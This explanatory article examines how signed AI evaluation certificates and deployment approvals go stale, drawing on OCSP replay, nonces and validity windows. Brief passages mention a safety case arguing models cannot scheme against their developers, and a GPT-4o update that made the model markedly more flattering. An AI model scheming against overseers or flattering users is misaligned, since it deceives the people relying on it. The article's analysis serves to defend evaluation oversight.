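# Keeping Signed AI Evaluation Certificates Current: Replay, Nonces and Short Validity Windows

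## How can a genuine certificate for an AI model become misleading?

A signed evaluation certificate for an AI model is a short digital document in which an evaluator records the model's name, the test it took, the date and the result. The evaluator attaches a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. A regulator, a customer, or a program acting for either can then use the certificate without having watched the test or trusting whoever handed it over. A second kind of document permits a model to do a particular job.

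Both kinds of certificate can become outdated while their signatures remain valid. The developer may replace the model, or the evaluator may withdraw its approval, and the signature on the old file will still verify. Web certificates, which tie a website's name to a cryptographic key, ran into the same problem long ago. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets software check whether a web certificate has been revoked, but the answer it delivers can also be out of date.

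### What a signature proves

A signature's age doesn't affect whether it verifies, because the calculation doesn't involve time. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes the steps for RSA, a widely used signature algorithm. The signer keeps a private key (n, d) and publishes a public key (n, e). To sign a message m, the signer applies a hash function h, which reduces a text of any length to a short value v = h(m). In practice, any change to the text produces a different value. The signer then computes s = vᵈ mod n and sends m and s together. The recipient gets m′ and s′, either of which someone may have altered on the way. The recipient computes v′ = s′ᵉ mod n, hashes m′ to get v″, and compares the two values. If they match, the text is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

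This check uses only the text, the signature and the public key, not the date, so a file that passes in 2026 will also pass in 2036. The recipient learns who signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out in its Digital Signature Standard that the recipient can also use the signature to convince a third party, which makes it hard for the signer to disown the message later. This benefits anyone who relies on an evaluator, but it also means that an evaluator who later doubts a signed statement cannot undo the signature and has to publish a second statement about the first.

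*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signed digital credentials, warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Verification under the standard does require more than a mathematical check of the signature. The credential must be an authentic and current statement of its issuer, and the status check must succeed "if present". This leaves a gap, because a credential cannot fail the status check if its issuer has provided no status to look up.

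### Issuers, relying parties and old papers

The issuer signs a statement, and the relying party acts on it. According to Microsoft's documentation, the relying party may be a person or a computer. It could be a hospital's purchasing officer, or a script that refuses to send patient data to any model without a valid certificate. There is usually also a holder, often the company that sells the model, which stores the statement and passes it on. Shirey notes that a certificate can be kept in a public directory without special protection, because nobody can forge the signature. This is convenient, but it means the relying party can receive a perfect copy without ever contacting the issuer, and so may not learn that the issuer no longer stands by the statement.

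Issuers can defend against this crudely by writing an expiry date into the statement. The validity window is the time between the earliest and latest moments at which a relying party should accept the statement. But the issuer picks the expiry date on the day of signing, by guessing how long the facts will hold. If the guess turns out too generous, the issuer can revoke the statement, which means withdrawing it early. The date of revocation may differ from the date on which things went wrong. For web certificates, Shirey separates the revocation date, when the issuer declared the certificate invalid, from an "invalidity date", which can record when someone stole the key. Similarly, if an evaluator discovers in October that a September test had a bug, everyone who relied on the result in between relied on a wrong statement that was still in force.

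A certificate is superseded when a later model, evaluation or approval replaces the one it describes. The certificate is then out of date, even if no one has revoked anything.

Replay means presenting a genuine but old signed message as if it were current. Shirey's definition of a replay attack requires malice or fraud, but the relying party's software cannot detect motives, so a salesperson who presents an outdated certificate by mistake produces the same result as someone who does it to deceive.

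In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests snapshot A, one fixed version of a company's chat model, on 1 September. That day it signs a statement that A passed and an approval for A to work in customer support until 31 December. On 10 September the evaluator withdraws the approval. On 12 September the company shows a new customer the two documents signed on 1 September.

The customer's software confirms that both signatures are good, that nobody has altered the text and that 12 September falls inside the approval's validity window. Every check passes, although the evaluator withdrew the approval two days earlier, and the same papers could go on passing until 31 December, 112 days after the withdrawal. The customer lacked a status statement, which is a signed answer to whether another signed statement still stands. To reveal the withdrawal, the status statement would have to have been signed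 after it.

### A record, a permission and a measurement

Sporny and colleagues introduce credentials with two everyday examples, an education certificate and a driver's licence. A traffic officer wants to know whether a licence is still in force, but people don't ask that about a degree.

An evaluation statement resembles the degree. It is a signed record that a named model version obtained a stated result on a stated date. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version, in which benchmarks run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware can sign a report of what it contains. The signed record ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. In the paper's prototype, a compressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters got 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.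 That will remain the score from that run whatever happens to the model. Passing an expiry date would not make the record false, and revoking it would make sense only if the record itself turned out to be wrong.

An approval statement resembles the licence, because it gives permission for a stated use in the present. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, sharply distinguishes this permission from audits and benchmarks, which describe a system without settling whether anyone may operate it in a given hospital or power grid. Saparning's proposed certificate would contain the deployment's identity and scope, the version of the policy applied, the decision with any conditions, a hash of the supporting evidence, an expiry date and a revocation status. The signed revocation status can only show whether the certificate was revoked at the time of signing, so Saparning has the issuer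 publish revocations in a public log, where a relying party can check for later changes.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding when to deploy AI systems, requires someone to assess what a test result is evidence for before permission is given. A good score therefore does not compel approval, and the score still stands if an approval is later withdrawn.

In hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software, and sometimes the model, loaded on it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this procedure for an AI system that helps judge grant applications. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the program code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompt template and the security settings. It signs the combined hash along with the time and a nonce, an unpredictable value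 that ties the report to one request. An outside verifier then compares the hash with a public list of approved components.

Live evidence of this sort can show what the servers are running, which neither the record nor the permission can, but it also has limits. The agency drew up and signed the list of approved components when it adopted its policy. If it has since changed its mind, a fresh measurement will still match the outdated list. The measurement can also be out of date, because an old one can be replayed. Schnabl and colleagues say that the protocols in their paper omit replay prevention, which a real deployment would need. In the September case, even flawless proof on 12 September that the company's servers were running snapshot A would have shown the customer only that the company was running a model whose approval had ended.

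### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

Relying parties usually want to use the record of a past test to conclude that the model in front of them is safe, but the record supports that conclusion only with other premises. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim about a hosted model into two assertions. The first is that some configuration underwent the evaluation and showed the property in question. The second is that people who use the service under its public name still reach that configuration. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a particular day, region or account. A claim is "bound" for a range of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same existing configuration for every c in C. Otherwise it is "unbound", which means it may still be true of whatever the evaluator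 tested, but a later user can't reliably reach that configuration. The evaluator's signature on the September record is evidence for the first assertion, but not for the second on any date after the signing.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as one instance of a general problem. Writing Warr(C) for "inference C has enough support for its declared use", Reynolds states the principle as

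Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can each have good support while the argument that chains them together has none. The two must match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence must bridge the difference. A mismatch is easy to miss when both inferences use the same noun. The developer tests "the model" and the customer uses "the model", so readers may assume without proof that these are the same object. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where vendors advertised tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

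A certificate may become misleading even if the model snapshot hasn't changed. Srivastava holds that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it, and the configuration includes the prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards around the model. If Snapshot A is given a tool that issues refunds, the result is a system that the September evaluator never saw. That system may still be safe, but the certificate is no longer a reason to think so, and a customer looking at a valid signature may not notice.

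### Four ways to go out of date

In the simplest case, the developer releases snapshot B and moves its customers from A to B. The evaluator's signed statements about A are still true, and A's approval may still be in force, but neither document covers the model that customers now use. Replacement can also be partial. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) lists an OpenAI notice under which the company's o3 model left ChatGPT on 26 August 2026, while the API, the interface for other companies' software, did not change. A certificate for o3 would have stopped being relevant to ChatGPT users that day but remained relevant to API users.

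Srivastava's rule is that a claim returns to "unresolved" once its evidence no longer applies. This seems right for snapshot B, which may well be safer than A. Some developers prefer to carry results forward. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro treats a result below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability as grounds to assume that models developed before the next scheduled tests lack the capability too. How far such a result applies to later models depends on how fast models improve between tests, and a signature has no bearing on that.

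A later evaluation can also overturn the result even if snapshot A has not changed. If a second team finds that the test questions had leaked into A's training data, "A scored 94% on this test on 1 September" would still be true, but "A refuses dangerous requests" might not be, so a narrowly worded record stays accurate longer than a verdict. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme against their developers, wanted it to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They also wanted future reviewers to ask developers to justify how long such a case remains valid, because the developer is actively building many of the capabilities that would undermine it. An overturned result does not automatically cancel an approval. Srivastava's rules require the responsible authority to review the decision, but the approval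 remains in force until the authority acts, even though the evidence for it no longer holds.

In the invented case, the approval is withdrawn on 10 September. Saparning lists grounds for withdrawal: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a system that has changed beyond its approved scope, and a regulator's decision to move the thresholds. The last can apply even if the model hasn't changed and the test had no flaw. The customer could not have discovered the withdrawal by examining snapshot A on 12 September, because the decision was in the issuer's records. Web authorities have some experience in distinguishing such cases. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* lists separate codes for a superseded certificate, an operation that has ceased and a privilege that the authority has withdrawn. Before there was a policy, some authorities attached the same code to every revocation and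 others attached none. For an AI company's customer, "superseded" may only mean that it is time to upgrade, while "privilege withdrawn" is a reason to stop using the model.

In the remaining case, the operator changes the weights, the hidden instructions or the safety filters but keeps the model's name, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering. Outsiders have little information with which to check for such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) found no complete public link between the evaluated version and the served version at any of nine providers. The issuer may not know about the change either, so if asked whether the certificate is still valid, it would answer in good faith that it had not withdrawn it. The web offers less guidance here, because a website has to prove in every secure connection that it holds the key named in its certificate, while an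 ordinary AI service gives its customers no comparable proof that it is running the model named in an evaluation.

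## Why can an old "good" answer pass an OCSP check?

The customer in the September case had two signed documents but no status statement to check them against. Web software has been able to request a status statement about a web certificate since 1999, when the first version of OCSP appeared. The current core standard is RFC 6960, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's technical standards body. The statement, called an OCSP answer, can pass every check in that standard even after the issuer has revoked the certificate.

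### The request and the answer

The older way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is to download a list of revoked certificates that the issuer publishes periodically. OCSP lets software ask about a single certificate instead. Santesson and colleagues give large stock trades and high-value transfers of funds as cases where a periodic list may not be timely enough. The relying party's software, called the client in the standard, sends a request to a server called the responder and does not accept the certificate until an answer arrives.

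The request identifies the certificate by its serial number, a hash of the issuer's name and a hash of the issuer's public key. The key hash is needed because nothing prevents two issuers from choosing the same name. The request may also include optional data, such as a nonce. It does not contain the certificate itself, so the responder is not asked to examine the certificate's contents.

The responder returns a signed answer or, if it can't handle the request, an error such as "tryLater". Errors are unsigned, so a client can't tell a real one from a forgery. The signature on an answer must come from the issuer, a responder the client already trusts, or a responder to which the issuer has delegated the job through a specially marked certificate.

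The answer gives the certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". At a minimum, "good" means that the issuer has not revoked any currently valid certificate with that serial number. It doesn't necessarily mean that the issuer ever issued such a certificate, or that the certificate was within its validity window when the responder answered. *PKI Scalability Issues* (2004) adds that the responder does not check the certificate's signature or trace it back to a trusted root, so the client must do both.

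"Revoked" covers both permanent revocation and a temporary hold. Since 2013, a responder may also return it for a serial number that the issuer has no record of issuing. In all these cases, the client should reject the certificate. "Unknown" means that the responder doesn't know about the certificate, usually because it doesn't serve that issuer, and the client may try another source.

### Four times and six checks

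A signed answer can contain four times:

- **thisUpdate** is the most recent time at which the responder knew the status to be correct.
- **nextUpdate** is the time by which newer information will be available. It is optional, and the period from thisUpdate to nextUpdate is the answer's validity window.
- **producedAt** is the time at which the responder signed the answer.
- **revocationTime** appears only in a "revoked" answer and gives the time of the revocation or hold.

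The difference between thisUpdate and producedAt matters because a responder can put a new signature on old information. *OCSP responses with very old thisUpdate are accepted as secure* (Kario, 2013) describes a responder that drew on a revocation list with a very old thisUpdate and no nextUpdate. When Kario queried it with the OpenSSL command-line tool, the tool verified the answer and reported the certificate as "good".

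Before accepting an answer, the client must confirm that:

1. the answer is about the certificate named in the request;
2. the signature on the answer is valid;
3. the signer is the party the request was meant for;
4. the signer currently has authority to answer for this certificate;
5. thisUpdate is "sufficiently recent";
6. nextUpdate, if the answer has one, is later than the current time.

The standard doesn't specify how old thisUpdate can be and still count as "sufficiently recent", so each client has to choose its own limit. If nextUpdate is missing, the responder is indicating that newer information is always available, and the client's limit is the only time limit left.

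Software sometimes gets these checks wrong. MITRE's *Netty* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how Netty, a widely used toolkit for building network programs, did not compare the certificate in the answer with the one in the request. A genuine "good" for one website's certificate could therefore be accepted for another website's certificate from the same issuer. NVD's *CVE-2026-56821* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a Netty component that detected out-of-date answers but still reported the certificate as valid. Netty's developers have fixed both flaws.

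Enforcing the time limits can also block access to websites whose owners have done nothing wrong. HARICA (2024), a Greek certificate authority, reported that a software upgrade had left it serving old answers. Browsers that checked OCSP followed the rules by treating these answers as stale and refusing to connect to the affected websites.

Even without a bug of this kind, an OCSP client that carries out all six checks correctly can accept a replayed, outdated answer, because none of the checks tests whether the issuer has signed a newer one.

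### Why responders sign in advance

The OCSP standard allows responders to sign answers before they are requested, so thisUpdate may not be close to the present. Santesson and colleagues note that computing a signature significantly increases response time, which makes a responder easier to overwhelm with a flood of queries. A responder that signs in advance can compute one signature and send the same file to everyone who asks about that certificate.

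The savings grow with the number of users. In *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (RFC 9919, 2026), Ito, Wilson and colleagues address systems with up to hundreds of millions of certificates and even more relying parties. In their design, caches around the network can hold copies of a presigned response, so many clients never need to contact the responder.

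The security section of RFC 6960 warns that presigning lets someone replay an old "good" answer "prior to its expiration date but after the certificate has been revoked". It advises operators to weigh the benefit of presigning against the probability of a replay and the consequences of a successful one. *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension* (Sharma, 2024) likewise warns that until an old answer expires, a copy of it can be used to show the certificate as valid, even though the responder now has a different status on record.

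### Two days in March 2023

Ito and colleagues print an example with these times, all in GMT:

| Field | Time |
|---|---|
| thisUpdate | 19 March 2023, 01:00 |
| producedAt | 19 March 2023, 01:00 |
| nextUpdate | 21 March 2023, 01:00 |

In their example, which explains caching and involves no revocation, a client asks for the answer at 01:00 on 20 March, halfway through the window. But suppose the issuer revokes the certificate at that moment, and the responder immediately signs a new answer with the status "revoked". There are now two genuine answers about the same certificate, and neither has expired.

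At 15:00 that afternoon, a client asks about the certificate and receives the old answer. The answer names the right certificate, and its signature is still valid. The signer is the expected one and still has authority to answer. The answer's thisUpdate is 38 hours old, which is recent enough for a client that accepts answers throughout their window, and its nextUpdate is still ten hours away. The client therefore accepts the certificate. The old answer will keep passing the check until 01:00 on 21 March, 24 hours after the revocation.

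That period is the exposure time, the length of time after revocation during which an old "good" statement can still pass a correct check. For a client that accepts answers until they expire, and a revocation that falls inside the window,

exposure time = nextUpdate − time of revocation

In the March example, an old "good" answer could keep passing for up to 48 hours after a revocation, depending on when the revocation came. A client could shorten this period by rejecting any answer more than, say, 24 hours old. But it would then also reject the only answer available when nothing had been revoked and the responder had not yet signed a newer one.

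Ito and colleagues allow a small tolerance after nextUpdate for differences between clocks, and mention one day as a possible setting where time synchronisation is poor. That setting would double the exposure time in the March example to 48 hours. A slow client clock would also lengthen the exposure.

### What a replay requires

To replay an answer, someone needs a copy saved before the revocation and a way to get it to the relying party. Responders generally answer anyone who asks, so the copy is easy to get. In a 2013 discussion among certificate issuers and browser makers, Gervase Markham of Mozilla said an attacker who had wrongly obtained a certificate would want to collect a valid answer for it straight away.

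Delivering an old answer is harder if the client contacts the responder directly. Sharma describes an attacker who sits on the network path between them, intercepts the request and returns an earlier answer. A shared cache can also return an old answer without any attacker. In the March example, the web headers sent with the answer at 01:00 on 20 March allow shared caches to keep it for 86,000 seconds, just under 24 hours. If an office's cache fetched its copy moments before the revocation, it could keep serving "good" to the whole office for most of the next day.

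An old answer is much easier to deliver when the website supplies it. In OCSP stapling, the client asks the website's server for its copy of the certificate's current status. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Multiple Certificate Status Request Extension*, an earlier IETF standard, says this reduces network delays for the client and load on the issuer's servers. But Pettersen (2010), then a developer at the browser maker Opera, pointed out in *Possible revocation delay issue with TLS stapling* that a malicious server can keep presenting an unexpired "good" after the issuer has revoked its certificate. When clients ask the responder directly, new visitors are protected as soon as the responder updates its answer. With stapling, they depend on the server to pass on the update, and a malicious operator has every reason to keep using the old answer.

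A client can't tell how old an answer is from when it arrived. As Relyea (2013) explained in *OCSP Stapling and Short-Lived Certificates Proposal*, the answer may have passed through several parties on the way, so the client can rely only on the date inside the signed text. If an answer is valid for seven days, many users will learn of a revocation sooner, but a user under active attack, for whom revocation matters most, may not learn of it until the seven days are up.

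Checking the signature doesn't detect a replay either, because the replayed answer is unaltered and the new "revoked" answer has no effect on the old file. A client that received both answers could compare their dates and use the later one, but it can't do this if it receives only the old answer.

### The September case with a status service

The September case would look different if the evaluator ran a status service modelled on OCSP. Suppose that on 9 September, the day before the withdrawal, it signed a "good" answer about the approval, valid for seven days, the same window as in a sample answer that Ito and colleagues print. The parts would correspond as follows.

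| OCSP | September case |
|---|---|
| Web certificate | Approval for snapshot A to work in customer support |
| Certificate issuer | Evaluator |
| Website | Company offering the model |
| Client | Customer's software |
| Serial number and issuer hashes | Identifier of the approval and its issuer |
| Responder | Evaluator's status service |
| "Good" | The evaluator has not withdrawn the approval |
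| "Revoked" | The evaluator has withdrawn it |
| "Unknown" | The status service doesn't know about the approval |
| thisUpdate and producedAt | 9 September |
| nextUpdate | 16 September |
| revocationTime | 10 September |

On 12 September, two days after the withdrawal, the company hands over the approval with the saved "good" answer, much as a web server would staple one. The customer's software runs all six checks and accepts it. The status service still shortens the time the withdrawn approval can pass, because the saved answer stops working on 16 September, six days after the withdrawal. The approval on its own would have kept passing for 112 days. If the customer's software had queried the status service directly on 12 September, and the service had already updated its answer, the response would have shown the withdrawal.

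The comparison works for the approval, but much less well for the evaluation statement, which reports a past test. A "good" answer about the statement would mean only that the evaluator had not retracted it. That answer could be correct and seconds old even while the company was serving snapshot B to all its customers.

People who consult an old test record may instead want to know whether the evaluator's signing key was trustworthy on the day of the signature. OCSP has an optional feature for this called the archive cutoff. A responder can keep revocation records after certificates expire and state how far back they go. In the standard's example, a responder that keeps records for seven years gives a cutoff date seven years before its answer. If the evaluator's certificate came from an issuer whose responder did this, a researcher could use those records years later as part of the proof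 that the evaluator's signature on the September result was reliable when made, even if the certificate had since expired.

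## What does a nonce prove, and what does it cost?

The client in the March example couldn't check whether the responder had signed a newer answer. A nonce makes that check possible. It is an unpredictable value that the client puts in its request and the responder includes in the text it signs. An answer signed the day before can't contain the value, because the client hadn't generated it yet.

### The exchange

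1. The client generates a random value and puts it in the optional part of the request, alongside the details that identify the certificate.
2. The responder looks up the status, copies the value into its answer and signs the whole, so the signature covers both.
3. The client verifies the signature, makes the other checks, and compares the value in the answer with the one it sent.

If the values match, the responder must have signed the answer after the client generated the nonce. If the client in the March example sends its request at 15:00:00 and gets a matching answer one second later, the responder signed within that second. The client can conclude this even if its clock is wrong by a day, because it only has to remember the nonce it sent. The "good" answer from 19 March doesn't contain that nonce, so a client that insists on a match will reject it.

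A match proves less about the status. Sharma writes in *RFC 9654* that the nonce ensures the client has the responder's most recent answer, not an old copy. But the responder may be using old records, so the client still has to check thisUpdate. Kario found one responder putting new signatures on an old revocation list. Issuers can also be slow to pass information to their responders. Ristić (2025) writes in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that some took "ages" to tell theirs about new certificates. In January 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets industry rules for web certificates, imposed a 15-minute limit.

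The proof also applies only to the moment of the check. If a client checks at 09:00 and the issuer revokes the certificate at 09:05, the client will go on trusting it until it asks again. For a client that demands a matching nonce every time, and ignoring the second or so that the exchange takes,

exposure time ≤ time between checks + responder's delay in recording the revocation

With presigned answers, the issuer largely determines the exposure time when it chooses nextUpdate, but nonces let the relying party make much of that decision by choosing how often to ask.

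### How long and how random

OCSP at first set no limits on the length of a nonce. Sahni, in *RFC 8954*, the 2020 standard that introduced them, warned that without limits attackers might overload a responder or use the nonce to obtain a signature they wanted. Sahni allowed 1 to 32 octets (bytes). Sharma replaced that standard in 2024 and raised the maximum to 128, because some cryptographic algorithms produce longer nonces. The current rules are:

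| Length in octets | May a new requester use it? | What must a responder that supports nonces do? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Reject the request as malformed |
| 1–15 | No | It may answer without the nonce |
| 16–31 | No | Accept it |
| 32 | Yes | Accept it |
| 33–128 | Yes | It may answer without the nonce |
| More than 128 | No | Reject the request as malformed |

Thirty-two octets is therefore the only nonce length that a new requester may use and that every responder supporting nonces must accept. Responders still accept shorter nonces to support older software.

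A nonce does not prevent replay if an attacker can predict it. Sahni explains that the attacker can request an answer containing the predicted value in advance and replay that answer later. In the March example, an attacker who knew on 19 March what value the client would send on the 20th could collect a "good" answer containing it, and the client would accept that answer because the values matched. Very short nonces have the same weakness even when they are random. One octet has only 256 possible values, so an attacker could collect an answer for each of them, whereas 32 octets have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is far too many to collect. Both standards therefore require a cryptographically strong random number generator, and Sahni adds that the client must generate a new value for each request.

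### When the answer comes back without the nonce

A responder that only has presigned answers can't include a nonce, because it signed them before the client generated the value. OCSP gives the client no way to find out in advance whether a responder supports nonces. Ito and colleagues tell a responder that can't include the nonce to return its ordinary answer without it. The client should not reject that answer solely because the nonce is missing, and must check the answer's times instead. In their design for large systems, clients shouldn't normally send a nonce.

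The fallback lets clients work with responders that never sign on demand, but it removes the protection the nonce was meant to provide. If someone on the network path returns the old "good" answer from the March example, the client finds no nonce, falls back on the times and accepts the answer. It is exposed for as long as a client that sent no nonce. An honest responder without nonce support would send the same kind of answer, so the client can't distinguish the two cases.

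To limit the damage, Sharma recommends a short interval between thisUpdate and nextUpdate, the other standard remedy for replay. Ito and colleagues set a stricter rule that a client must reject any response without the expected nonce if it can determine that the responder supports nonces. They leave it to future versions of OCSP to provide a way to determine this within the protocol. Until then, the operators of clients and responders have to agree on nonce support separately.

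That is hard to arrange between every browser and every certificate authority, and Ristić reports that the mode of OCSP that resists replay is "seldom supported or used". An evaluator with a few hundred customers could arrange it by contract. Without such a contract, a customer whose software sends a nonce may believe it is getting live answers when only the validity window protects it.

### The cost of a fresh answer

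With presigning, the number of signatures depends on the number of certificates. In the forum thread *OCSP Reliability Shout Out*, a user of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, calculated that each Let's Encrypt certificate needed 13 status answers over its lifetime, each valid for seven days. Those 13 signatures could serve every visitor to a website for about three months. If nonces are used instead, every check needs its own signature.

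Aas reports in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025. More than 140,000 a second arrived at its content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of answers. Let's Encrypt's own servers, the origin, received 15,000 a second, so the cached copies absorbed roughly 89% of the traffic.

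If all those clients had required nonces in 2025, none of them could have used a cached copy. The origin would have had to sign more than 140,000 answers a second, or about 12 billion a day. That is about 20 times the 600 million signatures that Let's Encrypt was preparing in 2021 to make in 24 hours, so that it could replace 200 million certificates in an emergency.

Signing on demand is practical if many clients can share the result. Let's Encrypt (2022) describes replacing regular presigning with a system that signs an answer when it is needed and stores a copy. To test the system, engineers emptied a sixteenth of the content network's cache, and the origin handled about 12,500 requests a second. They worked up to emptying the whole cache. An ordinary cache refills as answers pass through it, but this would not help with nonces, because an answer signed for one client's nonce is of no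 use to the next client.

Two outages in 2017 showed how much the service depended on its cache. Let's Encrypt's *May 19, 2017* (2017) explains that a software change made its servers reject many properly formed requests, with error messages that the content network couldn't store. The stored answers expired about 12 hours later, and the content network's servers all sent requests to the origin at once. The traffic overwhelmed the origin, and internet providers mistook it for an attack and discarded much of it. About 80% of requests failed for nearly 17 hours, including requests for new certificates. Let's Encrypt's *July 17, 2017* (2017) describes a 71-minute failure that affected only answers that weren't in the cache. It would have affected every answer if clients had required nonces.

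An evaluator would probably have far fewer requests to answer. If 100,000 deployments each checked once an hour, they would generate about 28 requests a second. But if they checked before every prompt, the load would grow with the number of prompts.

Signing on demand also requires the responder's key to be available at all times in a service that takes requests from strangers. With presigning, the key can stay on a separate machine from the servers that send the responses. Anyone who stole the responder's key could sign a "good" response with any nonce, and the client would find that the nonce matched. Ito and colleagues recommend marking the responder's certificate so that clients needn't check whether it has been revoked, and they therefore want the certificate to be relatively short-lived. But NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, which describes an OCSP service for the company's device certificates,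 shows a responder certificate with this mark that was valid for three years.

Checking a certificate's status can also compromise privacy. Aas explains that when a browser asks about a website's certificate, the certificate authority learns which site someone is visiting and from which internet address. Ristić adds that the requests travel unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can learn this too, although ordinary secure connections also leak the name of the site. Presigned answers have the same problem if the browser requests them directly. With stapling, the website supplies the answer so the visitor doesn't have to request it, but an answer fetched in advance can't contain the visitor's nonce. An evaluator that ran a live status service would learn which hospitals and banks were relying on which models, and how often they checked.

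Online checks also take time and need a connection. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure for a Central Bank Digital Currency* (2024) warns that they slow down payments and are unusable when the parties are offline. They would also be unusable for a model running on a factory network with no internet access.

### Why Let's Encrypt closed its service

Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt chose not to record who was visiting which site, but it noted that the law could compel a certificate authority to collect this information. It also wanted simpler operations, since OCSP had taken up considerable resources every year. The CA/Browser Forum had made the change possible in August 2023, when it voted to make OCSP optional.

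Some users wanted Let's Encrypt to keep its OCSP service. In the forum post *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, one user who had spent time getting stapling to work properly argued that other people's bad implementations were no reason to undo that work. The user saw Let's Encrypt's restraint in collecting data as a reason to stay with it, not to close the service. They also noted that email and other services use certificates, and called it "sheer madness" to expect every client to manage revocation lists.

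The point about other software is persuasive, and Let's Encrypt had warned that the closure might affect some programs other than browsers. The privacy argument is weaker as a defence of OCSP in general, because a policy of not collecting data doesn't protect anyone from a later legal order. It does work for the author's own website, since a visitor who receives a stapled answer doesn't need to contact the certificate authority. But others in the thread replied that Chrome and Edge, with about 70% of users between them, didn't properly check OCSP anyway. A single website operator couldn't fix that by configuring their own site carefully.

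The closure is stronger evidence against online status checks at the scale of the public web than against nonces. Let's Encrypt relied on shared copies of its responses, which can't contain each client's nonce, and still found the service too burdensome to keep. Ristić thinks OCSP could remain in use in private settings where one party controls both ends, perhaps with compulsory live checks.

### When no answer arrives

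If the responder doesn't answer, the client must either accept the certificate anyway (soft fail) or refuse it (hard fail). The OCSP standard calls for hard fail, but browser makers mostly chose soft fail because responders were slow and unreliable when browsers began to use them widely.

Ristić calls soft fail pointless against an active attacker, who can block the query and keep using the revoked certificate. A nonce doesn't help, because the client receives no response to check. The client also can't tell an attack from a server failure, since OCSP error messages are unsigned. Google turned off these checks in Chrome in 2012.

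Soft fail can still be useful when the attacker doesn't control the network. For example, macOS uses OCSP to check whether Apple has revoked an app developer's certificate. According to EFF, a digital rights group, this lets Apple stop malware from opening on people's computers. A malware developer usually can't block the victim's connection to Apple, whereas someone impersonating a website often has to interfere with the victim's connection anyway.

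On 12 November 2020, Apple's responder failed for several hours, and many Mac users couldn't open the apps they used every day (The Eclectic Light Company, *Last Week on My Mac*, 2020). Apple had designed the check to soft-fail, letting apps open without an internet connection. But Daring Fireball (2020) explains that Apple apparently hadn't allowed for a reachable server that didn't respond. The check therefore hard-failed by accident. Apple promised an encrypted replacement for the check, better protection against server failure, and a way for users to opt out. It also stopped logging the internet addresses the checks came from.

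### What each choice would mean for a deployed model

AI services already use both policies for other kinds of check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a soft fail, in which a request still completes, unfiltered, if the filter for harmful content is down or too slow. The response then contains an error message, which Microsoft advises developers to check for so that an application can refuse to show the unfiltered text. Intel (2026) describes a hard fail in its service for verifying AI hardware. If the service needs a check from NVIDIA's verification service and can't get one, it doesn't issue the token, the signed result that a customer would rely on. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, so Intel recommends that client software be able to retry.

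Suppose that in the September case, the customer's software asks the evaluator's status service for a fresh answer each morning before the support model starts work. If the service is running, the software learns of the withdrawal at the next check. But under soft fail, anyone who can block the query can keep the withdrawn approval in use until it expires on 31 December. The company selling the model has a motive to block the query, and may be able to if the software runs on the company's platform.

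Hard fail removes that opportunity, but makes the customer's support desk depend on the evaluator's servers. An outage as long as the one in May 2017 could close the desk for a whole working day, even though the evaluator had withdrawn nothing. Every other customer with the same policy would have to stop too. This may be acceptable for a customer support model. But if the model helps to sort emergency calls, a sudden stop could be more dangerous than another day of use under an approval whose status nobody can confirm.

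An operator could compromise by letting the model keep running for a few hours after the last "good" answer and then stopping it. During those hours the operator would be relying on an old answer, and would have to decide how old an answer to accept.

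## How short must a validity window be?

Shortening the validity window of presigned answers reduces the exposure time but leaves the issuer less time to repair a fault before clients start rejecting unrevoked certificates.

### The lightweight profile

RFC 9919, by Ito and colleagues, replaced the 2007 standard RFC 5019 in February 2026. It is a profile of OCSP, meaning that it narrows the options in the full standard and makes some of them compulsory. The main change from RFC 5019 is a newer hash function, and the approach to time is essentially the same.

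The core OCSP standard lets a responder leave out nextUpdate, but the profile requires it, and a client must reject any response without it. The client must also check that the current time falls between thisUpdate and nextUpdate. Each request covers a single certificate, and a short request must use HTTP GET, which lets caches between the client and the responder store the response. The client must keep its own copy and reuse it instead of sending another request.

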